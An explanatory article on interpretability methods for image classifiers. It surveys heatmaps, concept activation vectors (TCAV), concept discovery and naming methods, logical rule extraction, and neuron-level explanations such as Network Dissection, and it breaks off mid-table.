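# Concept-based and logic-based explanations of image classifiers

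## What it means to explain an image classifier with concepts and logic

An image classifier is a trained model that scores an image for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "bedroom", "kitchen" and "street". The class with the highest score becomes the label, but the model gives no reason for it. Concept-based explanations try to supply a reason in the terms people use for what they see, such as objects, parts, shapes, colours and textures. Logic-based explanations join those terms into a rule, for example that a bed and a wall together are enough for the label "bedroom".

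Training rewards a classifier for correct labels. As Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, it does not force the model to use concepts or rules that people understand. An explanation in human terms is therefore something like a translation, and it may leave things out or add things the model does not use.

### From pixels to class scores

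A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, three per pixel (for red, green and blue). A neural network turns this grid into class scores through a sequence of layers, each computing new numbers from the previous layer's output. A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given image or for one region of it.

Filters are the most relevant units here in a convolutional network. A filter is a small grid of weights that slides across its input and produces a map, with high values wherever the input resembles the filter's pattern. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examines a network that takes an image 224 pixels square. Its first layer has 96 filters, each 7 pixels square, which move two pixels at a time. The network sets negative values to zero and keeps only the largest value in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood, which leaves 96 maps of 55 by 55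 numbers. Four more convolutional layers do much the same to the maps they receive, ending with 256 maps of 6 by 6. Two more layers combine all 9,216 of these numbers, and a final step converts the result into one probability per class.

The filters' weights come from training, in this case on 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. To find out what the filters responded to, Zeiler and Fergus traced the strongest activations back to the pixels that caused them. Filters in the second layer responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour, and filters in the third to textures such as mesh. The fourth layer had filters for dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth had filters for whole objects, such as keyboards. Some units deep in the network therefore respond to things that have names, which gives concept-based explanation a starting point. But it is easy to misname what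 a filter responds to. One fifth-layer filter responded to image patches that seemed to have little in common, until the tracing showed that it was responding to the grass behind the objects.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, and multiplies each patch by a learned matrix to produce a vector (a list of numbers). The model adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position, and it puts one extra vector, which belongs to no patch, at the front of the sequence. In each layer, self-attention updates every vector with a weighted mixture of all the others. The class scores come from the final state of the extra vector.

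A convolutional filter receives only a small neighbourhood of its input, whereas self-attention lets any patch influence any other from the first layer on. The vector that started out as the top-left patch may, some layers later, mostly carry information from elsewhere in the image. Inferring a concept's location from the position of an active unit is therefore riskier in a transformer than in a convolutional network. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) gives the example of a learned feature for "yawning animal" whose activation is scattered over several distant regions of the image.

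Vision-language models process text as well as images. The best known is CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021). CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, which output vectors in the same space. Radford and colleagues trained them on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. For each batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way) of the N true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N mismatched pairs. The trained model classifies a photograph by comparing its vector with the vectors of sentences such as "A photo of a bedroom." and picking the closest. This gave 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, without using any of its labelled training images.

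The sentence given to CLIP can name a concept instead of a class, so CLIP can estimate whether an image contains a lamp or a striped pillow even when no one has labelled it. These estimates can be wrong. Radford and colleagues found CLIP weak at counting objects, and a single word like "crane" could mean either the bird or the machine.

### What a heatmap leaves out

The usual way to explain a classifier's output is with a heatmap, which colours the regions of the image that influenced the score. Zeiler and Fergus made early heatmaps by sliding a grey square over a photograph and recording the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian", and the network's top prediction changed to "tennis ball". Some other methods calculate how much a small change to each pixel would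 change the score. Others hide many random combinations of regions and fit a simple model to the results.

A heatmap can reveal that a classifier relies on the background, for example, but it only marks locations, and many of the things people count as reasons are not locations. *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* (Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid, 2021) gives examples. If a classifier detects pain in faces, highlighting an eye does not show that the narrowed lids mattered, because a wide-open eye, which indicates startle, would occupy the same pixels. If a person counts as harmless because they carry no weapon, highlighting the flower in their hand does not show that the absence of a weapon was the reason. Highlighting every window of a building does not distinguish a tower, where the windows are above each other, from a bungalow, where they are side by side.

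Other work supports this. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), a user study, notes that general attributes such as colour and image quality have no particular pixels to highlight, and suggests that heatmaps may lead people to give these attributes too little weight. *Position* (2024), a critique of explanations that ignore context, discusses heatmaps for the relations "below", "behind" and "above", and concludes that readers would struggle to tell them apart without the captions.

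Heatmaps can partly show when the absence of something matters. Some distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it, and *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) discusses a handwritten "3" for which the lack of strokes on the left is informative. This works for digits because a reader can guess which stroke is missing, but if a heatmap highlights a blank patch of bedroom floor, the reader can't tell whether the missing object is a sofa, a desk or a bath.

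A single heatmap also cannot show that regions are alternatives to each other. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) shows a photograph of a goldfinch in which each of several regions is enough on its own for the classifier to classify it as a goldfinch with high confidence. At best, a heatmap conveys that one region and another both mattered, even when either would have been enough.

### Concepts and rules

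A concept is a property that a person can name and recognise in an image. An explanation method uses a concept vocabulary, a fixed list of the concepts its explanations may mention. If a classifier relies on something outside this list, the method has to attribute the result to something else.

Many methods get their concepts from a probe dataset, a set of images with labelled concepts that researchers use to examine a classifier after training. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) describes one example, ADE20K, which has about 25,000 images of everyday scenes. A single expert annotator outlined and named the objects in these images, and often their parts, using 3,169 labels. Broden, a larger collection that includes ADE20K images, adds textures, materials and colours. According to *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network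 Dissection* (2017), it covers 1,197 concepts, and one pixel can have several labels at once, such as "cat", "leg" and "black".

Such labels are inconsistent, which adds noise to any rule that uses a concept like "ground". When the ADE20K annotator relabelled 61 images six months later, only 82.4% of the pixels got the same label as before. In one image, the same area was labelled "snow" the first time and "ground" the second. Two outside annotators who labelled 20 of the images differed from the expert on 58.5% and 75% of the pixels, largely because they left objects out.

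One can also use labelled examples to look for a concept inside the network. A concept vector is a direction in a layer's activation space that represents one concept. Rabold and colleagues treat the concept as present when the similarity between the layer's activations and the concept vector exceeds a threshold.

Once there is a yes or no for each concept, logic can combine them. A literal is a statement that a concept is present ("bed") or that it is absent ("not sofa", written ¬sofa). "And" (∧) requires both sides to hold, and "or" (∨) requires at least one. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is a set of alternatives, each of which is a list of literals that must all hold. Here is an invented rule for "bedroom":

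(bed ∧ wall) ∨ (pillow ∧ lamp ∧ ¬sofa)

Suppose image A shows a bare dormitory with a bed against a wall, and image B shows a living room with pillows on a sofa and a lamp beside it.

| | Concepts present | bed ∧ wall | pillow ∧ lamp ∧ ¬sofa | Whole rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | bed, wall | true | false | true |
| Image B | wall, pillow, lamp, sofa | false | false | false |

Image A satisfies the rule because one true alternative is enough. Image B fails only because of the sofa, and without the literal ¬sofa the rule would classify this living room as a bedroom. Some methods still avoid negation. *Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, 2026) uses only "monotone" DNF, in which every literal stands for the presence of something, so adding an object to an image can never make a true formula false. This makes the search for rules easier,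 but it assumes that classifiers mostly add up positive evidence.

DNF treats an image as a checklist, so it has the same trouble with towers and bungalows that heatmaps have: both buildings contain windows. First-order logic gets around this with variables that stand for individual parts and with statements about how the parts relate. In the notation that Rabold and colleagues use, where ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and", a toy rule for towers would be:

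```
tower(X) :- contains(X, A), isa(A, window),
            contains(X, B), isa(B, window),
            top_of(A, B).
```

That is, X is a tower if it contains a window A and a window B, and A is above B.

### Connecting a rule to the classifier

The bedroom rule is true of image A regardless of what the classifier does with it. The rule explains the classifier only if something connects the two, and methods differ in how much they try to explain and in what that connection is.

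A local explanation covers one image. For example, a classifier labelled a photograph "bedroom" because of the bed and the lamp. A global explanation covers a class or the whole classifier. Vasu and colleagues connect the two with different audiences. A person who asks why a system gave their photo a particular label needs a local explanation, while an auditor looking for systematic bias needs a global one. Global explanations are harder to get right because they should hold for every possible input, and *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) notes that extracted rules usually do so only approximately.

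Most of the methods are post-hoc, meaning that they explain an already trained classifier without changing it. The alternative is to build a classifier that explains itself, such as a concept bottleneck model, which predicts concepts first and derives the class from them. Vasu and colleagues prefer the post-hoc approach because they think fully interpretable vision models take a lot of engineering work and still reach only modest accuracy. However, a post-hoc rule can misdescribe the classifier, so the connection between the two needs checking. There are roughly three kinds of connection.

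Researchers have extracted rules from neural networks since 1988, according to the review *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023). "Decompositional" methods find rules for individual units and chain them together from input to output. *Learning Interpretable Logic Rules from Deep Vision Models* (Geng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method, VisionLogic, which turns neurons in a network's last layer into logical statements and then uses causal tests to connect each one with something visible. Naming the neurons is the weak point, because a rule about neurons could match the network very closely even if the claim that a certain neuron means "bed" is only roughly true.

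**Rules fitted to outputs.** This approach collects the classifier's outputs on many images and searches for a rule over concepts that reproduces them. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) traces this "pedagogical" approach to Craven and Shavlik, who in 1994 treated rule extraction as the problem of learning the function a network computes. It needs no access to the network's internals. Vasu and colleagues, for example, blur parts of an image and record how the score changes. But the evidence covers only the images tested. Rabold and colleagues use a mixed approach, finding concepts in a network's inner layers and then fitting rules to its predictions.

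**Expert rules matched to the image.** Mirhaji and colleagues start from experts' rules for identifying bees. Their system, FLUENT, selects the rule that best fits the classifier's label and a set of separately predicted concepts. This guarantees sensible vocabulary, but ties the explanation to the classifier most loosely of the three approaches. They state that the selected rule "is not a reconstruction of the classifier's internal decision process", so it could describe the bee correctly without reflecting why the classifier gave its answer.

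### Faithfulness, plausibility and fidelity

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. For a classifier, a faithful explanation reports what the output actually depends on. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because it gives the judge no reason for doubt.

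Researchers can measure plausibility fairly easily by asking people, but faithfulness is much harder to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem for language models. Researchers cannot observe the decision process directly, so they use proxies, and different proxies can lead to different conclusions. The same difficulty applies to image classifiers.

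The most common proxy is fidelity, a score for how well an explanation or a set of rules reproduces the classifier's outputs. For explanations that output probabilities, *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) measures the disagreement as

D = E[(g(X) − f(X))²]

where f(X) is the classifier's probability for input X, g(X) is the explanation's, and E is the average over a chosen distribution of inputs. A lower D means higher fidelity. For yes-or-no rules, the simplest version is the share of images on which rule and classifier agree. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of such metrics, lists many variants, including the precision of a single rule and agreement only on inputs near the one in question. Fidelity figures from different studies are therefore often not comparable.

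Fidelity also differs from accuracy, which compares a rule with the true labels. If a classifier sorts 100 photographs into "bedroom" and "other" and gets 80 right, and a rule agrees with it on 90, the rule's accuracy could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. It is 70% if the classifier was right on all ten disagreements, and 90% if the classifier was wrong on all ten. A rule can be more accurate than the classifier only by disagreeing with it on some images, which lowers the rule's fidelity.

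An explanation can have perfect fidelity without being faithful. Suppose a classifier responds to the texture of blankets, and every bed in the test photographs has a blanket on it. The rule "bed, therefore bedroom" will agree with the classifier every time but give the wrong reason. Exposing the error requires a photograph of a bed without a blanket, either taken that way or edited to remove it.

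## Testing whether a classifier relies on a named concept, such as stripes for zebras

One way to avoid the blanket problem is to strengthen the blanket concept in the network's activations and see whether the bedroom score rises. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) works roughly like this. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method. Its running example is whether a classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras.

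### From striped pictures to a score

The user collects pictures of striped things and random pictures. These don't need to come from the classifier's training data, and for some concepts 30 pictures from an image search were enough. The user runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer. If that layer has m units, each picture becomes a point in m-dimensional space. A linear classifier finds the flat boundary that best separates the striped points from the random ones. The concept activation vector, v, is the unit vector perpendicular to this boundary that points to the striped side.

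For a zebra photograph x, let f(x) be the layer's activations and h(f(x)) the zebra score that the rest of the network computes from them. The sensitivity of the zebra score to stripes is the rate at which it changes when the activations move a tiny distance along v:

S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h contains one number per unit, namely how fast the score changes with that unit's activation. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with positive sensitivity:

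TCAV = |{x ∈ X : S(x) > 0}| / |X|

where X is the set of zebra photographs. Here is an invented example with four photographs, a layer of only two units, and v = (0.6, 0.8):

| Photograph | Gradient | Sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 | yes |
| 2 | (0.5, 1) | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 | yes |
| 3 | (1, −0.5) | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | yes |
| 4 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 | no |

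The TCAV score is 3/4, or 0.75. Photograph 3 counts as much as photograph 1, although its sensitivity is a tenth as large.

Any set of pictures produces a vector, even a set with nothing in common, so a high score may be an accident. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random pictures each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5. Random directions average 0.5 because reversing a vector turns a score of 0.9 into 0.1, but a single random direction can easily score close to 0 or 1. In one layer of GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed this test. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" always ranked as the most important texture. For many of these comparisons, the researchers trained the vector for stripes against pictures of dots and meshes instead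 of random pictures, since related textures tend to have overlapping vectors.

Some of the other results were troubling. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and "arms" mattered more than other concepts for "dumbbell", presumably because the training photographs showed people holding dumbbells.

To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a one-word caption printed at the bottom. For one network the caption always matched the photograph, and for the others a random word replaced it with varying probability. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions to measure how much each relied on the photograph. All four relied mostly on the photograph for cabs, but for cucumbers how much they did so depended on how often the captions had been right. The TCAV scores closely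 followed both patterns. When 50 people looked at heatmaps for two of these networks, they correctly identified whether the photograph or the caption was more important only 52% of the time, about the same as guessing, and they were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. The experiment is good evidence for TCAV, but the case was unusually easy because there were only two candidate concepts, the experimenters knew both, and a caption is easy to separate from a photograph.

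### What the score leaves open

A TCAV score measures sensitivity to one concept at a time, which can help find errors. Kim and colleagues applied it to a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4, and found that a type of aneurysm typical of grade 2 had a fairly high score for grade 1. The model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and the doctor they consulted wanted the model to give the aneurysms less weight.

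The TCAV score does not show whether a concept is necessary or sufficient, or how it combines with others. Suppose s and b measure how strongly an image shows stripes and a horse-like body. One classifier computes s + b and another computes s × b, and each outputs "zebra" when the result is above 0.5. For a typical zebra, with s = b = 1, a small increase in s raises both results at the same rate, so both classifiers get a TCAV score of 1 for stripes. But if the stripes disappear completely, s + b is still 1 while s × b drops to 0, because the first classifier follows the rule "stripes ∨ body" and the second "stripes ∧ body". Telling them apart requires removing the concept altogether, which is the aim of concept erasure.

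Correlated concepts cause another problem. Kim and colleagues trained a vector on photographs of CEOs and used it to rank pictures of stripes, and the top three were pinstripes because the vector had come to represent suits. *ICON decomposition* (2026), a paper on auditing networks for several concepts at once, describes this as a general weakness, since a concept's score includes the contributions of correlated concepts. If all the example beds have blankets on them, the vector for "bed" will partly point towards blankets. So TCAV requires photographs of bare beds just as much as a fitted rule does.

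The scores are also unstable. *ICON decomposition* notes that they can shift with small changes to the concept examples, and that adjacent layers of the same network often give inconsistent results. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) finds that with N random pictures, the variance of the vector and of the sensitivities shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but the variance of the TCAV score may not shrink at all if some images have zero sensitivity, because the score counts each image as a yes or a no. In the table above, turning v by 11 degrees one way would flip photograph 3 and lower the score to 0.5, while turning it 11 degrees the other way would flip photograph 4 and raise the score to 1. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) replace the count with a smooth function, so that an image with almost no sensitivity no longer counts fully for or against. This should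 make the score steadier, but it doesn't help if the examples define the wrong concept.

### Different probe datasets, different explanations

Many users take their concept examples from an existing probe dataset. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested how much the choice of dataset matters. They explained the same convolutional network, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, once with ADE20K and once with Pascal, both labelled parts of the Broden collection.

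For each of 32 fairly common concepts, they trained one concept vector on ADE20K and another on Pascal. Given one image with the concept and one without, the vectors ranked the image with the concept higher 92% of the time in ADE20K and 88% in Pascal, on average. Yet the two vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular, with a mean cosine similarity of about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly below zero for "rock". This can happen because many different directions in a layer with hundreds of units can separate the same pictures. The comparison covered vectors, not TCAV scores, but there is little reason to expect two nearly perpendicular directions to give the same derivatives.

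Other methods had the same problem. One was a simple baseline that predicts the classifier's output from a weighted sum of labelled concepts. Its top concepts for three scenes were:

| Scene | With ADE20K | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |

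Network Dissection, which labels individual neurons with concepts, also gave about half of 123 neurons very different labels depending on whether it used the ADE20K or Pascal dataset. One neuron was labeled "pool table" using ADE20K and "horse" using Pascal.

The datasets contain different pictures. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20K images. According to the supplement to *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Pascal's bedroom images tend to be close views of a person or animal on a bed, while ADE20K's show whole rooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that a concept-based explanation applies only to images like those in the probe dataset, and they recommend using a probe dataset that resembles the classifier's training data.

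The supplement also describes a way to measure how good the match is. The researchers replaced the classifier's last layer with one trained on the probe dataset to imitate the original predictions. The new layer reproduced 75.7% of them on ADE20K and 63.7% on Pascal. An explanation restricted to labelled concepts is unlikely to do better, since the new layer could use all the network's features. I would treat these numbers as a ceiling for any rule fitted to the same data.

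### Concepts that are harder than the class

Explaining "bathroom" with "bathtub" assumes that the network recognises bathtubs and uses them to recognise bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether concepts are easier to learn than the classes they are used to explain. They trained a linear model for each concept on the features of a standard network and scored it with normalised average precision, which allows comparisons between common and rare categories. The median score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. For a dataset of bird species, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

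They then examined the five most important concepts in the explanations for ten random scene classes, this time using a method that breaks a prediction down into concept vectors. All ten explanations included at least one concept that was harder to learn than the class itself. For example, "bathroom" scored 43.3%, and all five of its concepts scored lower: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%).

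The comparison somewhat favours the classes, because a whole network was trained on them, while only a linear model on top of existing features was trained on the concepts. But using features from a network trained on the scenes made no significant difference. If the scene classifier recognised bathrooms by their bathtubs, "bathtub" should be easy to predict from those features. The method more likely found a correlation. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class, which they regard as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

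### How many concepts people can use

Explanations at the time often used hundreds of concepts, and Network Dissection used all 1,197 in Broden. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested much shorter lists with 125 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw a photograph and 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and marked which were present. The interface turned these answers into explanation scores for four scene classes, and the participant guessed which class the classifier had chosen. A comparison group saw ten example images per class instead of concepts.

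| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

For the concept explanations, the last column shows how often the participant's answers gave the classifier's choice the highest score. The study used only photographs for which the explanation agreed with the classifier, so a participant who marked every concept correctly would have scored 100%. Participants therefore fell short because they missed concepts in the pictures. The advantage over example images is under five percentage points, which is small given standard deviations of 22 to 30 points.

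In a second part, participants saw how the correctness of an explanation rises with its length and picked the length they preferred. Explanations with 8 concepts got 28% of the choices, those with 16 got 33%, those with 32 got 21%, and those with 64 got 6%. The paper's recommended limit of 32 is based mainly on these preferences, since accuracy hardly changed between 8 and 32. The participants had little experience with machine learning, and Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that a developer looking for a bug might accept a longer list.

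### Letting the network supply the concepts

TCAV can only test concepts that someone has already thought of. Other methods look for recurring patterns in the activations, which people then have to interpret. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review, finds two main approaches, clustering and matrix factorisation.

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, a method that finds concepts by clustering image segments. ACE takes about 50 images of a class and cuts each into segments at three scales, to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It resizes every segment to the size of a full image, runs it through the network, groups segments with similar activations, and drops the outliers. Each remaining group is a concept, and TCAV scores its importance.

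For "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. The researchers inspected 50 training images and found a jersey in 48. They also pasted segments of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes tested, the network labeled more than 80% of these collages correctly. The arrangement of the parts seems to matter little for such classes, so a checklist of concepts may describe how the classifier recognizes images better than it would describe how a person does.

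The groups of segments looked coherent to people. Thirty participants found the odd one out among six images 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with concepts labelled by hand. They agreed less about names: on average, 56% used the most common word for a concept or a synonym of it. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". The choice of name would matter in a rule, because a person seen from behind has no visible face.

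Matrix factorisation avoids sorting each segment into a single group. CRAFT, by Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), crops regions from images and stacks their activations into a matrix A, with one row per region. It then looks for two smaller matrices with no negative entries such that

A ≈ U Wᵀ

Each column of W is a concept vector, and each row of U lists how much of each concept a region contains. Because neither matrix has negative entries, concepts can add up but never cancel out. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) explains that the method assumes activations are never negative, which is true of any network that sets negative values to zero. CRAFT can also split a concept into sub-concepts and mark where each one appears. In one example, a network classified the "Man on the Moon" photograph as a shovel. CRAFT's two most influential concepts were dirt and what looked like ski pants, which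 people wear to shovel snow. A heatmap could have highlighted the astronaut's legs, but it could not have shown why they mattered.

Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, point out that ACE's resizing and padding distort what the network receives. Their method, HU-MCD, cuts images up with Segment Anything, a model trained on human-drawn outlines, and masks the background within the network's layers instead of painting it over. It also builds on an earlier method, MCD, that represents a concept as a subspace (several directions together) and not as a single vector. This allows an exact accounting. If a is the activation vector of the last hidden layer and w holds the weights for a class, then

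w · a = w · a₁ + … + w · aₙ + w · a_rest

where a₁ to aₙ are the parts of a that belong to the n concepts, and a_rest is whatever they leave over. The last term shows how much of the class score the concepts fail to explain. The sum works out however one divides up the vector, though, so it can't confirm that a part deserves the name someone gives it. It also requires a layer with only linear steps after it.

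In a test with 41 participants, each question showed a highlighted region and five concepts from the same class, and asked which concept the region belonged to. Participants could choose up to three. They were right 70% of the time with HU-MCD, 43% with ACE and 31% with MCD. ACE scored much lower than the 99% above because it is harder to tell apart concepts of the same class. Even with HU-MCD, participants found only 67% of the concepts recognisable. HU-MCD also did better than ACE when the researchers removed concepts in order of importance and measured the fall in accuracy, and at least about as well as MCD when they added concepts back. These results cover only ten classes, and the concepts for one of them, "tailed frog", included human hands.

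A sparse autoencoder is another way to factorise activations. It is a small extra network that rewrites an activation vector a as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then reconstructs a from the list:

z = TopK(W_enc(a − b)),  with training minimising ‖a − W_dec z‖²

TopK keeps the K largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec serves as a concept vector. There can be many more concepts than units, but only a few are active for any one image. Results from a method called TEXTER suggest that this matters most for transformers.

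### Putting names to discovered concepts

A discovered concept needs a name before it can appear in a rule. Vision-language models like CLIP can automate the naming, and some methods take the concept vector directly from CLIP's encoding of a word. But matching a classifier's features for a whole image with text can name something in the image without showing that the classifier relied on it. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto show a photograph that a classifier labelled "cat". An existing method of this type gave the explanation "cushions", which were also in the picture.

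TEXTER first finds the six neurons or autoencoder units that contributed most to the classifier's prediction for a photograph. It then generates an artificial image that activates these units strongly. It maps the classifier's features for that image into CLIP's embedding space and compares them with 130 candidate phrases, which a language model and a vision-language model have written for the class and the photograph. For a photograph of a cat, the result was "whisker spots".

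If the artificial image captures what mattered, the classifier should give it the same label as the original. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, did so for 92% of 1,000 test images without a sparse autoencoder and 83% with one. For a vision transformer, the autoencoder raised the figure from 11% to 99%. So individual units are a poor place to look for concepts in transformers, at least with this technique, while the autoencoder is unnecessary and sometimes harmful for convolutional networks.

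The evidence for the phrases is weaker. Yamauchi and colleagues used CLIP similarity to measure how well the phrases matched the artificial images. For ResNet-50, TEXTER's phrases scored 0.227, the older method's 0.207, and randomly picked phrases 0.205. But TEXTER had chosen its phrases by comparing them with those same images in CLIP's space, so this measure was bound to favor it. In a more independent test, the researchers located each phrase in the original photograph and then revealed or hid that region. TEXTER also beat random phrases on this test, but for ResNet-50 the scores were close when regions were revealed, at 0.490 and 0.482.

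Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, reverse the order and start from the names. A language model proposes 25 short phrases per class, such as "pointy ears", which keeps the list within Ramaswamy and colleagues' limit. To find where a phrase applies, the method draws a small red circle at each point of a grid on the image and has CLIP compare each circled version with the phrase. The results form a matrix S, which takes the place of U in the factorisation:

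A ≈ S Wᵀ

CRAFT learns both matrices, but this method fixes S and learns only W, so every concept vector has a name from the start. For a new image, the method keeps W fixed and estimates how much of each concept is present.

On 500 ImageNet classes, Akash and colleagues measured how far the prediction recovers when they insert the top concepts and how far it degrades when they delete them. Higher scores are better on both. Their method scored 0.973 for insertion and 0.902 for deletion, while CRAFT scored 0.918 and 0.808. FACE, a factorisation method that also tries to preserve the classifier's output but leaves its concepts unnamed, did better on deletion, with 0.939. When the researchers let their method learn S freely, its deletion score fell from 0.902 to 0.507, so the phrases evidently help it find directions that the classifier depends on. These scores don't show whether each direction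 matches its phrase, which a control with deliberately wrong phrases would help to test.

Two further tests give reason for doubt. On photographs of skin lesions, deletion scored only 0.418. The concepts were mostly located on the border of the lesion and the skin around it, while the classifier's evidence seems to have been in the interior. With a vision transformer, deletion scored 0.02. That score is partly an artefact, because the class scores come from the transformer's extra vector, which the deletion left untouched. But the concept maps were also poor. "Large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and "cold blooded", which is hardly a visible property, highlighted the rock and water around a crocodile.

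## Describing single neurons with logical formulas

TCAV and related methods represent a concept as a direction across all the units of a layer. A simpler approach is to find which concept, or combination of concepts, a single neuron responds to. In a convolutional network, the neuron is usually a filter, and researchers can compare its activation map with the outlines annotators drew around objects in the same image.

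### Matching a neuron to a concept

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, made this comparison with the labelled images in Broden. They run every image through the network and record the neuron's activation at every position. They then choose the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed, enlarge each map to the size of its image, and mark the pixels where the neuron is above the threshold. For each concept, they calculate the intersection over union:

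IoU = |N ∩ C| / |N ∪ C|

Here N is the set of marked pixels and C the set of pixels labelled with the concept, both taken over the whole dataset. An IoU of 1 means the two sets are identical, and 0 means they don't overlap. The concept with the highest IoU becomes the neuron's label, but the neuron only counts as a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

That cutoff is low, partly because the activation threshold limits the IoU a neuron can reach. If walls cover 10% of all pixels, a neuron that is active on 0.5% of all pixels can have an IoU of at most 0.05 with "wall", even if it responds only to walls. Still, the example detectors on Bau and colleagues' project page only reach IoUs of about 0.09 to 0.29, so the labels are rough descriptions even in good cases.

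To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed people 15 images per neuron with the most active regions highlighted, and asked whether the label described most of these regions. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by humans. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden has few labels for the simple patterns that early filters respond to. Both comparisons left out neurons that people had not found interpretable, about a quarter of those in the last layer.

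They also tested whether individual neurons match concepts better than arbitrary directions in the layer do. They applied a random rotation to the layer's 256 neurons, so that each new "neuron" was a mixture of all the old ones. A rotation loses no information, and the rest of the network can undo it and produce the same outputs. Yet the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Training had evidently aligned some concepts with single neurons, which is the main justification for studying neurons one by one.

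### Adding "and", "or" and "not"

A single label can still be misleading. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) describes a neuron that Network Dissection labels "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula with ten concepts raises the IoU to 0.17. The formula joins pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and so on with "or", and excludes football fields. The neuron seems to respond to sports grounds in general, for which the vocabulary has no single word.

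Their method looks for the formula with the highest IoU. The operators work pixel by pixel, so "A and not B" covers the pixels in A that aren't in B. The first four rows of the table below come from an illustration in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026). Each digit stands for one of six locations and is 1 where the neuron is active or the concept is present.

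| | Locations | Shared with neuron | Covered in total | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 111000 | – | – | – |
| A | 110011 | 2 | 5 | 2/5 |
| B | 110100 | 2 | 4 | 2/4 |
| C | 101011 | 2 | 5 | 2/5 |
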